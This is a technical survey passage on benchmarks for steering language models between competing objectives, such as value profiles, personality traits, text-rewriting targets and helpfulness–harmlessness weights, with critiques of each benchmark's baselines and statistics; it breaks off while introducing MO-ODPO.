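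Plastic Labs itself suspected that the task was too easy. It wrote that good scores were unsurprising because answering one-off questions after seeing a few examples is very close to what the steering prompt already does. It asked other researchers whether the test should use conversations instead, and how to tell real adaptation from pattern matching.

GPT-4o wrote the statements, which adds to this worry because a model can score well by guessing which statements GPT-4o would attach to the same stereotype. The test includes no real person's opinions. Some of the labels are also odd. In the published sample, Leo agrees with gathering information systematically and double-checking all the details, which doesn't fit astrologers' usual description of Leos. The company left open whether experts should check the statements.

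### Choosing an answer to fit a profile of values

A team led by Jadie Adams at the software company Kitware built tests in which one request can combine several values. For *Steerable Pluralism*, the team relabelled two public datasets that people, not a language model, had annotated.

The first was the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit with answers written by chatbots. Three crowdworkers had annotated each answer with a moral rule of thumb, whether the answer agreed with the rule, and which of six values the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For each value, the Kitware team scored an annotation +1 if the answer agreed with the rule, −1 if it disagreed, and 0 if the value did not apply. The team then added the three scores and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1.

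One user asked how to force her husband to make friends. The first chatbot answer suggested threatening a break-up, which went against two rules about care, so it scored −2, or 0.17 after rescaling. The second suggested a serious conversation with him, which agreed with one such rule, so it scored +1, or 0.67.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, needed only rescaling because people had already rated its pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

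Each request in these tests is a profile that gives a desired level for each value. Six values at seven levels make 117,649 possible profiles for the moral questions, and HelpSteer2 allows 3,125. The model picks one of the existing answers instead of writing a new one. Its pick counts as correct if the human labels for that answer are closer to the profile than the labels for the alternatives. The tests used 336 moral questions and 500 questions from HelpSteer2.

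A profile differs from a weight vector because it sets a target level for each value. A target of 0.5 on care means a moderate amount, so an answer with more care is a worse match. The distance to the profile is still a trade-off function, but higher scores are no longer always better, so a Pareto front is no longer meaningful. A profile also treats all its values as equally important. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

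Their steering method, few-shot comparative regression, works as follows.

1. For each value in the profile, a program writes a prompt with a definition of the value and five example questions similar to the current one. The examples include scores derived from the human labels, and between them they cover every level of the scale.
2. A language model reads the possible answers side by side. For each one it writes a sentence of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100. In the more expensive version it does this five times, and the program averages the scores.
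3. The program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and calculates the straight-line distance from each answer's scores to the profile.
4. It selects the closest answer.

The paper's example is whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges. The model gave the amicable answer 83 for care and the other answer 0. Suppose it also gave them 50 and 83 for liberty (these two numbers are invented). If the profile is 1 for care and 0.5 for liberty, the distances are 0.17 and 1.05, so the program picks the amicable answer. If the profile is 0.5 for care and 1 for liberty, the distances are 0.60 and 0.53, so it picks burning bridges.

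The language model is not given the profile, so its ratings are the same whatever the user wants. The steering happens entirely in the arithmetic of the last two steps. The program can therefore store the ratings and reuse them for any profile. But the results show only how well a language model can judge values in existing answers, not whether it could write a suitable answer itself.

### How much better than guessing

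The obvious alternative is to describe the profile in the prompt and let the model choose. The team compared the two methods on a random sample of profiles, 60 for the moral questions and 50 for HelpSteer2, using two sizes of Meta's Llama model. The figures show the percentage of correct picks. Choosing at random would score about 50%.

| Dataset and model | Profile in the prompt | Comparative regression |
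|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral questions, Llama 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Comparative regression scored highest every time, but only the last result is far above guessing. The larger model did much better on HelpSteer2 but hardly better on the moral questions. Describing the profile in the prompt worked less well as profiles included more qualities, and on HelpSteer2 it was no better than chance with all five. Adding worked examples to that prompt did not help, so comparative regression's advantage does not come from the examples alone. Kaleido, an existing model trained to judge whether a statement supports or opposes a value, did only slightly better than chance.

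The extra accuracy was expensive. Without repeated sampling, comparative regression took Llama 3B 131 seconds per moral question, compared with 8 for the prompt.

Adams and colleagues call the differences between methods statistically significant because the standard error across all profiles is under 0.1. That calculation treats thousands of profiles as independent evidence, although they all use the same few hundred questions. For a single profile, 336 questions give a standard error of about 2.7 points. Averaging over profiles reduces this error but cannot make up for a small or unusual set of questions. An 11-point lead on HelpSteer2 is unlikely to be luck. It is much less certain that examples improved comparative regression, since the reported gains were only 0.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the model and dataset.

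The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The team tested reward models and language models that chose whichever answer they rated best, both of which ignore the profile. Both averaged about the same as random choice, but neither is the best fixed setting, which could do much better.

Suppose two answers to a question are labeled 1 and 0.75 for coherence. HelpSteer2 allows five requests for coherence: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The second answer is closer to four of them, so a program that always chose the less coherent answer would be right 80 percent of the time on this question without any steering. More generally, when testers sample profiles evenly, the answer with more moderate labels suits most of them. A fair comparison would therefore include comparative regression with a fixed profile of 0.5 for every attribute. If that also reached 55 or 60 percent, most of the apparent steering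 could be explained by a preference for moderate answers.

The example also shows that many of the requests are unrealistic. Few users want an incoherent answer, or a helpful one that is incorrect. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness rarely rank two answers differently in the original HelpSteer, so few answers fit a profile that sets one high and the other low.

### Where the model starts

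The two models that ignored the profile did much better when the profile was high on every value than when it was low on every value. Putting the profile in the prompt did not fully overcome this preference, and the prompted models still struggled with the low profile. Comparative regression did about equally well on both, presumably because the language model only gave ratings and did not make the choice.

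Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied this effect directly in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. The IBM team steered six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft in both directions along 32 dimensions, such as agreeableness, narcissism and political liberalism. To steer a model towards agreeableness, they told it to abide by principles such as "It makes me feel good to help other people". They then showed it other statements and asked whether it would say them. The statements came from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. To get a baseline, the team asked the same questions without any principles.

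Their steerability index measures movement from that starting point. For the upward direction it is

(distance from start to top − distance from steered position to top) / (distance from bottom to top).

"Top" is where the model would be if it always gave the agreeable answer, and "bottom" is where it would be if it never did. The downward index uses the bottom instead of the top in the numerator. The team represents each position as a probability distribution, to allow for the limited number of questions, and measures distance by how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other (the Wasserstein distance). To illustrate with single numbers, a model that starts at 0.8 and moves up to 0.9 has an upward index of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If it can also move down to 0.3, its downward index is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A negative index means the model moved in the wrong direction.

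Models generally moved more easily in the negative direction. With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini 0.10 and 0.31, and IBM's Granite 13B 0.12 and 0.15. Adding statements usually increased the effect, but Phi-3 medium in particular sometimes moved less with more of them. Miehling and colleagues suggest that this model may have defences against jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples, and their steering prompts look much like those jailbreaks.

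The asymmetry arises partly because a model's starting score limits how far it can move in each direction. A model at 0.8 cannot rise by more than 0.2, however steerable it is. To fall by 0.56 on average, Llama 3 8B must have started at an average of 0.56 or higher. Phi-3 mini started almost at the end of the scale for openness, so it could hardly move further in that direction.

The index measures movement from the starting point but divides it by the length of the whole scale, so it does not correct for how much room the model had to move. Dividing by the distance from the starting point to the relevant end would distinguish a model that resists steering from one that is already near that end. The model in the example above used 50 percent of its room upwards (0.1 out of 0.2) and 63 percent of its room downwards (0.5 out of 0.8), a much smaller difference than the original indices of 0.1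 and 0.5 suggest. Both measures are useful, since users also want to know how far the model can move in total.

Yes-or-no answers may be a poor guide to how a model writes, so the team also asked Llama 3 8B an open-ended question about whether it often started arguments with people. Without steering, it replied that it was an AI assistant and had no personal interactions. After being steered with one statement about ignoring other people's needs, it said it loved to "stir the pot". The change is vivid, but the example covers only one model and one trait. It also hints that steered models can turn into caricatures, a problem the team mentions but did not study.

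The benchmark cannot measure trade-offs or spillover because each statement is labeled for only one dimension. The results don't show, for example, whether making a model less agreeable also made it more narcissistic.

The starting point also matters for the other two benchmarks. Plastic Labs compared steered models only with each other. A model that is organised and conscientious by default will do well on the ESTJ's test without steering, and a row for the unsteered model would have shown this. *Steerable Pluralism* does include unsteered models, and their results revealed the preference for high values.

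### Still no standard benchmark

As of October 2026, none of these benchmarks has become a standard. The teams hardly built on each other's work. Miehling and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first benchmark for steering by prompt. *Steerable Pluralism*, published in 2025, stated that no steerable pluralistic benchmark existed, months after Plastic Labs had announced one. Each team used its own data and score, so a row rank of 90 percent, an accuracy of 59 percent and an index of 0.22 cannot be compared.

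Newer benchmarks have broadened the field but have not unified it. In March 2026, *FaithSteer-BENCH* listed several that test different things. AxBench compares methods for controlling particular concepts inside a model. CLaS-Bench tests whether steering can make a model answer in a given language while keeping the meaning. The list groups *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) with the IBM benchmark as tests of adapting to personas, communities and similar targets. It includes neither Plastic Labs' benchmark nor Kitware's. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* added another evaluation suite in October 2026.

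There is no firm evidence that the large developers have adopted a trade-off steerable benchmark for their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, agentic safety and alignment. Developers do report results on competing objectives. For example, OpenAI states in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, which it calls a "Pareto improvement". This compares two fixed models, so it does not show whether a user could steer Astra towards more caution or fewer refusals.

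## A text-rewriting test that separates missing the target from changing something else

*Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper by Chang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), presented a test that measures several qualities of every output, which the IBM benchmark does not. In the full study, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (March 2026), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues ask a model to rewrite a text, for example to make it harder to read and a little longer. Rewriting suits this kind of test because the original text gives every request a known starting point.

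### Four qualities measured by formula

The test places the source text, the request and the model's output in one space with four dimensions.

| Quality | What the formula uses | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Words per sentence and syllables per word (Flesch-Kincaid grade, roughly a US school year) | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections (Heylighen-Dewaele score) | 40.4 | 69.1 |
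| Lexical diversity | Average length of a stretch of text before repeated words become too common | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The endpoints of each scale come from 8,303 existing texts, excluding the most extreme 5 percent, so testing new models cannot shift them. Values beyond an endpoint count as 0 or 1, so a rewrite at grade 15 gets the same score as one at grade 12.9.

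Chang and colleagues chose formulas so that any measured error would come from the model under test, not from a mistaken reward model. A formula always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can check the calculation. The four formulas also allow independent control. For example, short sentences and short words make a text easy to read, and many nouns and few pronouns make it formal, so a writer can do both at once.

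The requests are artificial for a similar reason. Many benchmarks take their requests from chat logs, where people often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. A model could do well on such a benchmark by learning which changes usually go together. Chang and colleagues therefore picked source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps so that they spread more evenly over the four scales. For each request, a program chose three of the four qualities at random and moved each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, staying within the scale, while the fourth was supposed to stay the same. The main test has 64 texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests.

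The model receives an instruction such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal" instead of these numbers. The instruction uses "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. The model can't tell from "longer" whether the target is 0.3 or 0.4, so the researchers sort the requested and actual changes into the same three sizes before scoring them.

### Splitting the error into two parts

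The source is at position s, the target at t and the output at o. The steering error is the straight-line distance from o to t, so 0 is a perfect result.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality, and a user wants it harder to read but no more formal, with a target of (0.7, 0.3). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6). This is 0.1 too low on difficulty and 0.3 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.316.

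That number alone doesn't show which mistake the model made. To separate them, draw a line from s through t, the direction the user asked for, and split the error into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. Here the parts are 0.1 and 0.3. Each is then divided by a different distance:

- **Miscalibration** is the part along the line divided by the distance the user requested, from s to t. Here it is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the model missed by a quarter of the requested change.
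- **Orthogonality** is the part at right angles divided by the distance the text actually moved, from s to o. Here it is 0.3 / 0.424 = 0.707.

Orthogonality depends only on direction: it is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movement, here 45 degrees. A model that made the text easier instead, ending at (0.1, 0.3), would have an orthogonality of 0 because it stayed on the line, although it went the wrong way. Its miscalibration would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A model that copied the source unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1 and no sideways movement. Low orthogonality is therefore a good result only when miscalibration is also low.

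Chang and colleagues describe orthogonality as a measure of side effects, but it also rises when a model makes uneven progress on the requested changes. Suppose a user wants both difficulty and length to rise by 0.4, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 and leaves length alone. Orthogonality is again 0.707, even though nothing changed that the user wanted to keep. Orthogonality matches spillover, meaning movement on qualities the user did not mention, when the request concerns a single quality. In the main test every request concerns three, so a high value there can reflect spillover, uneven progress, or both.

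### How far the models missed

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Chang and colleagues calculated that picking positions at random on all four scales would give an error of 0.770.

Random positions are a weak baseline, though. A model that copied every text would do better, since its error would only be as large as the requested change. A model that ignored the request and always wrote a text in the middle of all four scales, the closest equivalent here to a best fixed setting, would also do better. The study reports neither baseline. Rough calculations from the sampling rule, assuming evenly spread sources and ignoring the sorting into three sizes, give errors of about 0.65 for copying and 0.53 for the middle of the scales. Llama's error is still lower than both, but it beats the middle of the scales by less than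 0.1, compared with more than 0.3 for random positions.

Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality, which measures how far the change departs from the requested direction, hardly improved. The best model on this measure, Llama-3.3-70B, still had a median of 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random movement in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91, so the model did respond to the request, but much of its movement was in other directions. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

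Some of this sideways movement follows a pattern. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B usually made it more formal too. The median error was 0.404 for requests that fit this pattern, such as "harder and more formal", and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as "harder and less formal". The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study also did worse on the second kind.

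For example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. It changed the opening from "well this happened last night" to "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". Formality rose from 41.2 to 64.0, but the long words raised the reading grade from 6.0 to 13.2.

The source of the habit is less clear. Chang and colleagues compared the correlations among the four qualities in the source texts with those that remain in the rewrites after controlling for the source and the request. Several changed sign, which they take as a hint that the model itself produces some of the coupling. They call this analysis preliminary. It covers one small model, and the source texts are not the model's training data, so the habit could still have come from the training data.

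### Better prompts, more attempts and training

Chang and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy on Llama 3.1 8B. They first varied the prompt, for example by asking the model to propose edits before making them, by adding specific advice such as "Reduce the use of contractions", or by telling it not to change anything else. That last instruction seems to have made the model edit too cautiously. Dropping it and adding specific advice lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction improved orthogonality somewhat, but the values stayed high under every prompt. The comparison between models used a prompt with this instruction, so the models' miscalibration might have been lower with another prompt.

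The next remedy, best-of-N sampling, has the model write N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. This mainly tests what the model is able to produce. If one of 128 attempts lands near the target, the model can write such a text but rarely does. If none does, that proves little, because the next attempt might succeed. With four attempts, the 8B model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any larger model reached with one. Because the scores come from formulas, the chosen text really is that close to the target. Each further doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so it was still about 0.25 or higher at 128 attempts.

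If good rewrites exist but are rare, training might make them common. The researchers trained an adapter for the same 8B model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. To keep the problem simple, they used only difficulty and formality, and each training request changed just one of them. They tested the model on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts. The table shows averages.

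| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

These figures are not comparable to the earlier medians because this task has two dimensions instead of four and one requested change instead of three.

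Training cut the average error by 60 percent, and a single attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the untrained one. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving the text far enough toward the target. The untrained model's miscalibration was 0.986, about what it would have been if the model had copied every text unchanged. It did copy 135 of the 1,024 texts, but after training it copied none. Training took about six GPU-days. Running best-of-128 on a whole test took up to eight GPU-hours and would have to be repeated for every new batch of requests.

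Orthogonality rose slightly with training, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The study's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but the results table lists that figure under best-of-128.) Much of the untrained model's good score comes from texts it copied unchanged, which have no side effects. If those copies count as 0, the texts it did change averaged about 0.17, so training barely changed the proportion of sideways movement.

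The last two rows show why the training signal should include both parts of the error. The model trained only to avoid sideways movement almost eliminated it, but its miscalibration was worse than that of a model that copies everything. The model trained only on miscalibration had worse miscalibration than the one trained on the full error. Chang and colleagues suspect that a partial signal leaves too much undetermined, because when the reward depends only on difficulty, changing the level of formality doesn't affect it.

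Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both qualities at once, which training had not included. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 for requests that followed the usual correlation between the qualities and 0.330 for requests that opposed it. After training, it was 0.322 and 0.317, respectively. They interpret the closing of this gap as a sign that the model controls the two qualities more independently. But the gap closed mainly because orthogonality got worse for requests that followed the correlation, while it barely improved for those that opposed it.

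Individual rewrites give better evidence of a new skill. The trained model also raised the farewell-party post's formality to 53.7, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5 and kept the reading grade at 5.8. The researchers picked this example because it showed the largest improvement in orthogonality, so it is not typical.

### Hitting a target or maximising a score

The user in the worked case wanted a text at (0.7, 0.3). Suppose testers had instead expressed the request as a weight vector with all the weight on difficulty. An output at (1.0, 0.9) would then score 1.0, beating a perfect hit, which would score only 0.7. A weighted sum rises with any quality that has a positive weight, so it cannot penalise going too far, and changes in a quality with a weight of 0 don't affect it. Distance to the target increases with both kinds of error. For the output at (1.0, 0.9), that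 distance is 0.67, more than double the error of the original rewrite.

For other qualities, a target makes little sense and a weighted sum works better. Few people asking about ibuprofen would set a target of 70 percent correctness, and most would welcome more caution if the answer kept all its detail.

Distance also leaves out priorities. It weights every quality equally, as the Kitware team's profiles do, so being 286 words too long is as bad as being two school grades too hard. Unlike a weight vector, a target doesn't specify which part of the request to give up when a model cannot satisfy all of it.

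A target may also combine qualities that no text can have together. Weight vectors avoid this problem because some achievable answer always has the highest total. The test keeps each quality within its own scale but does not check whether the combination is possible, and the training method assumes that every target is reachable. Part of the remaining error could therefore be unavoidable. Best-of-N helps estimate how much by showing what at least one model can reach. Having skilled human editors work on a sample of the same requests would give a better estimate, but the study does not include this comparison.

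### What the formulas miss

In one example, the trained model had to make a news article about the singer Natalia Kills much more informal. It wrote that she was "totally getting roasted" on Twitter and added "like" and "you know" throughout. Formality fell as requested, but the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. The test counts this rise as a side effect, though few readers would find the new version nearly three school years harder. When a small Llama model was asked which of two texts was harder to read, it agreed with the formula in 73 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Across properties, agreement ranged from 67 percent for lexical diversity to 84 percent for length.

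The formulas do not measure meaning either. A separate check removed rewrites unrelated to the source, but it only required the two texts to be broadly about the same events. In the farewell-party post, the author mentions a girl he likes. The untrained model's version calls her "an acquaintance from high school" and omits the romantic interest, and none of the four scores measures that loss.

Some limits would remain even with better measures. The model gets one attempt per request, while a real user could reply that the text is still too long. The newest models in the study, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, date from 2025.

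### Related tests in 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on 2026 models, so it is unknown whether orthogonality has stayed high as models improved. Several newer studies address related questions. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, by Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), tests control of style, which Chang and colleagues left for later. It asks models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for humour, clarity, formality and similar qualities at levels from 0 to 4, and GPT-4.1 judges which of two outputs has more of the quality. The score is the correlation between the requested and the judged order, where 1 is perfect. For humour in stories, Llama 11B scored 0.81 when the prompt set only humour and 0.36 when it also set a fixed level of persuasiveness. Qwen 14B's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. Interference between requests evidently varies a lot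 between models of similar size. Like Plastic Labs' ranks, this score does not measure the size of the differences, so it cannot detect miscalibration.

Control vectors, like prompts, can have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used control vectors on 67 behaviours and found that side effects were common and often asymmetric.

Other researchers have tried to make models hit numeric targets more accurately. *Taming CATS* (2026) fine-tunes models to simplify a text to a stated reading grade, which avoids vague words like "slightly" in the instructions. *GenCtrl* (2026) includes prompts that show a model how far its last answer was from the requested formality and have it try again.

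Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, make the most extensive use of feedback and test newer commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. With a single prompt, the models wrote a passage in the requested band of reading difficulty only 21 to 32 percent of the time. The researchers then added a program that measures the text, prompts the model to replace particular words or restructure sentences, and keeps an edit only if it brings the text closer to the band without losing too many of the source's names, numbers and keywords. This succeeded in 92.5 to 98.8 percent of cases, after an average of two or fewer rounds of editing. Guided editing therefore seems to take far less computation than drawing 128 independent attempts, although the task is easier because only one quality has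 to fall within a band.

The two success rates are not fully comparable, because the single prompts started from a topic and the editing program started from an existing passage. The program also optimises the same readability score that defines success, so a high rate does not show that readers would find the texts suitably easy or hard. In their pilot tests, Zhou and colleagues found that passages tended to come out too short, a side effect that grew as the requested difficulty fell. To get 300 words at the easiest level, their program has to set a target of 420.

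## Models trained for each balance as the yardstick

Formulas gave the rewriting test an exact target. A request for 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness has none, because nobody knows the best answers a model could give at that balance. The closest substitute is a model trained for exactly that balance. Tsoi and Dönmez trained five models, each for a different balance, and measured how closely two methods that need less compute matched their scores.

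### How the weight enters the training

They used multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023). MODPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where someone has marked the better one.

For each answer, DPO calculates how much training has raised the log-probability relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Let d be this increase for the better answer minus the increase for the worse one. The loss is −log σ(βd), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and β (here 0.1) limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer.

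In MODPO the pairs come from judgments of helpfulness, and a separate reward model scores both answers for harmlessness. Let m be the harmlessness score of the more helpful answer minus that of the other. The loss becomes −log σ(z), where

z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

and w is the weight on helpfulness. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose the more helpful answer leads by h points, and people choose it with probability σ(h), the usual assumption in this field. Training then pushes z towards h, so βd approaches wh + (1 − w)m, and the model comes to favour an answer according to the weighted sum of its advantages. If the more helpful answer leads by 1 point on helpfulness and trails by 2 on harmlessness, a model trained at w = 0.8 learns to prefer it (βd = 0.4), while a model trained at w = 0.5 learns to prefer the more harmless answer (βd = −0.5).

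In theory, reinforcement learning on a weighted reward leads to the same model as MODPO. MODPO needs less compute, taking 4.0 GPU-hours per model instead of 13.8 in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment. But every weight vector still needs its own training run. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

### Reusing models that already exist

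The coverage study used Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model from 2023, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tsoi and Dönmez trained adapters at w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The formula would divide by zero at w = 0, so that adapter is a plain DPO adapter for harmlessness. They then trained the specialists directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Nearest-model selection uses the trained model whose weight is closest to the requested one. The fine version chooses from all six adapters, and the coarse version from only three, at 0, 0.5 and 1. Merging averages the adapters on either side of the requested weight, parameter by parameter, so a request for 0.3 gets an equal mix of the 0.2 and 0.4 adapters. The idea of merging goes back to *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which blended models that were each trained on a single reward.

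Two existing models scored the answers on 700 test items: the Beaver reward model for helpfulness (higher is better) and the Beaver cost model for harmfulness (lower is better). The table shows the average absolute difference from the specialists' scores.

| Method | Reward gap | Cost gap | Comparisons whose interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine selection | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2 of 10 |
| Coarse selection | 2.01 | 2.79 | 1 of 8 |
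| Merging | 1.11 | 1.18 | 5 of 10 |

The averages omit w = 0.5, where the coarse set already contains the specialist. Across the six adapters, reward ranges from −2.24 to 8.48 and cost from −2.37 to 13.20, so the gaps for merging are at most about a tenth of each range.

The result for fine selection depends heavily on how ties were broken. Every requested weight lay exactly halfway between two adapters, and ties always went to the lower one. Choosing the upper one would have changed the reward gap from 1.06 to about 2.1 and the cost gap from 2.32 to about 0.8. Because every weight was a midpoint, the study also tested only equal blends.

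In the last column of the table, a 95 percent interval that includes zero means only that the test detected no difference, possibly because the test was too small. An interval from −0.2 to 1.5, for example, is compatible with both no difference and a large one. With only 20 questions, the intervals would be much wider, and all three methods might appear to match the specialists. To show equivalence, testers would decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and check that the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Tsoi and Dönmez make the same distinction and claim only that they detected no difference in those five comparisons.

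### When the specialist is the weaker model

An absolute gap also doesn't show which model was better. The scores at each requested weight show that the specialist often wasn't. Each cell gives the difference from the specialist in reward, then in cost. A positive difference is better for reward, and a negative one is better for cost.

| Requested weight on helpfulness | Adapter below | Equal merge | Adapter above |
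|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.02, −4.90 | −0.67, −2.82 | +1.21, −0.43 |
| 0.3 | −0.25, −3.44 | +0.17, −1.17 | +1.18, +0.28 |
| 0.5 | −1.04, −2.12 | +0.05, +0.15 | +1.01, +1.92 |
| 0.7 | +0.93, −0.73 | +1.55, +0.27 | +2.26, +1.18 |
| 0.9 | +1.05, −0.22 | +2.06, +0.45 | +3.73, +1.23 |

At w = 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, a neighbouring adapter beats the specialist on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Merging's largest reward gap from the specialist is 2.06, at w = 0.9, where the merged model's answers scored as more helpful. Someone who puts 90 percent of the weight on helpfulness would probably welcome that gap, since the cost score rises by only 0.45.

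The specialist gap shows this because it keeps the sign. When the weighted cost is subtracted from the weighted reward at each of the five requests and the results are summed, the specialists total −5.7, the merges 0.4 and fine selection 3.3. The gap is therefore −6.1 for merging and −8.9 for fine selection. The size of these figures depends on the arbitrary scales of the two Beaver models, but the sign does not, because both methods beat the specialists on the reward part of the sum and on the cost part.

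The study trained each model only once, from a single random seed, so some runs may have gone badly, and it would be rash to conclude that training for a balance is worse than blending. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs, since they reflect only which test items the researchers used. Several runs per weight would show whether 0.7 is a hard balance to train for or that run was unlucky. Until then, the finding that neither method reliably reproduces a specialist stands, but it gives no reason to think that users would be worse off.

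### Checking that the objectives compete

Helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict in this experiment, as both reward and cost rose with w across the six adapters. In a second study, Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether developers can predict such a conflict before training. For seven pairs of objectives, each including helpfulness, they made two measurements that took little compute. The first was the count of differing rankings mentioned earlier, which they call the conflict rate. The second was a correlation showing whether the starting model's more helpful answers also score higher on the other objective. They then trained MODPO models at several weights and compared them with the starting model.

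| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.027 | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.067 | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.202 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.774 | 0.16 | none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.181 | 0.85 | none |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.164 | 0.88 | none |
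| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.192 | 0.81 | none |

Concision behaved as a trade-off should. At w = 0.1 the answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness. At w = 0.9 they averaged 275 words and scored 0.690. The starting model wrote 202 words and scored 0.621. (The detailed scores do show one model, at w = 0.4, that was more concise than the starting model and also more helpful, but only by 0.007.)

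Pairing helpfulness with correctness gave the benchmark no real trade-off to test. The model trained at w = 0.1, with the least weight on helpfulness, scored highest on both helpfulness (0.702) and correctness (0.706). A user who raised w to 0.8 to get more helpful answers would have lowered helpfulness to 0.668, so 0.1 was the best setting whatever balance people wanted. On such a pair, even a perfect steering method has a steering gain of zero, and a real one can easily have a negative gain.

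Two of the three apparent conflicts in the UltraFeedback rows, which neither measurement predicted, disappeared from the scores without any retraining when the researchers suppressed repetition. As described earlier, the UltraFeedback models wrote very long, repetitive answers, and suppressing the repetition raised both scores. The same change also cut the length of the HelpSteer answers by about half, but their scores barely moved, so shorter text does not automatically raise scores. With repetition suppressed in the starting model too, the honesty and instruction-following models beat it on both objectives at every weight, and only truthfulness still fell.

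A benchmark should show that its objectives compete before it scores how well models can be steered between them. Counting conflicts in the data is an easy first check. A stronger check is to train a few models heavily towards each objective and see whether performance on the other drops. Evaluators should also record the answers' length and repetition, and generate the answers a second time with different decoding settings. If the apparent conflict depends on those settings, a steering score would partly measure their effect.

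Objectives that compete on average may not compete on every question. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives two contrasting examples. When someone asked for a senator's home address, the answer that supplied one scored 10 points higher on helpfulness than the alternative and 45 points lower on harmlessness. When someone asked for help with a phishing website, an answer that refused but offered guidance on legitimate work scored 17 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal and only 6 points lower on harmlessness. A test full of questions like the second would be a weak test of steering, because one kind of answer would suit almost everyone.

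### One model that reads the weights

The alternative to a family of models is a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Google with a method called MO-ODPO. Each training step has four parts.

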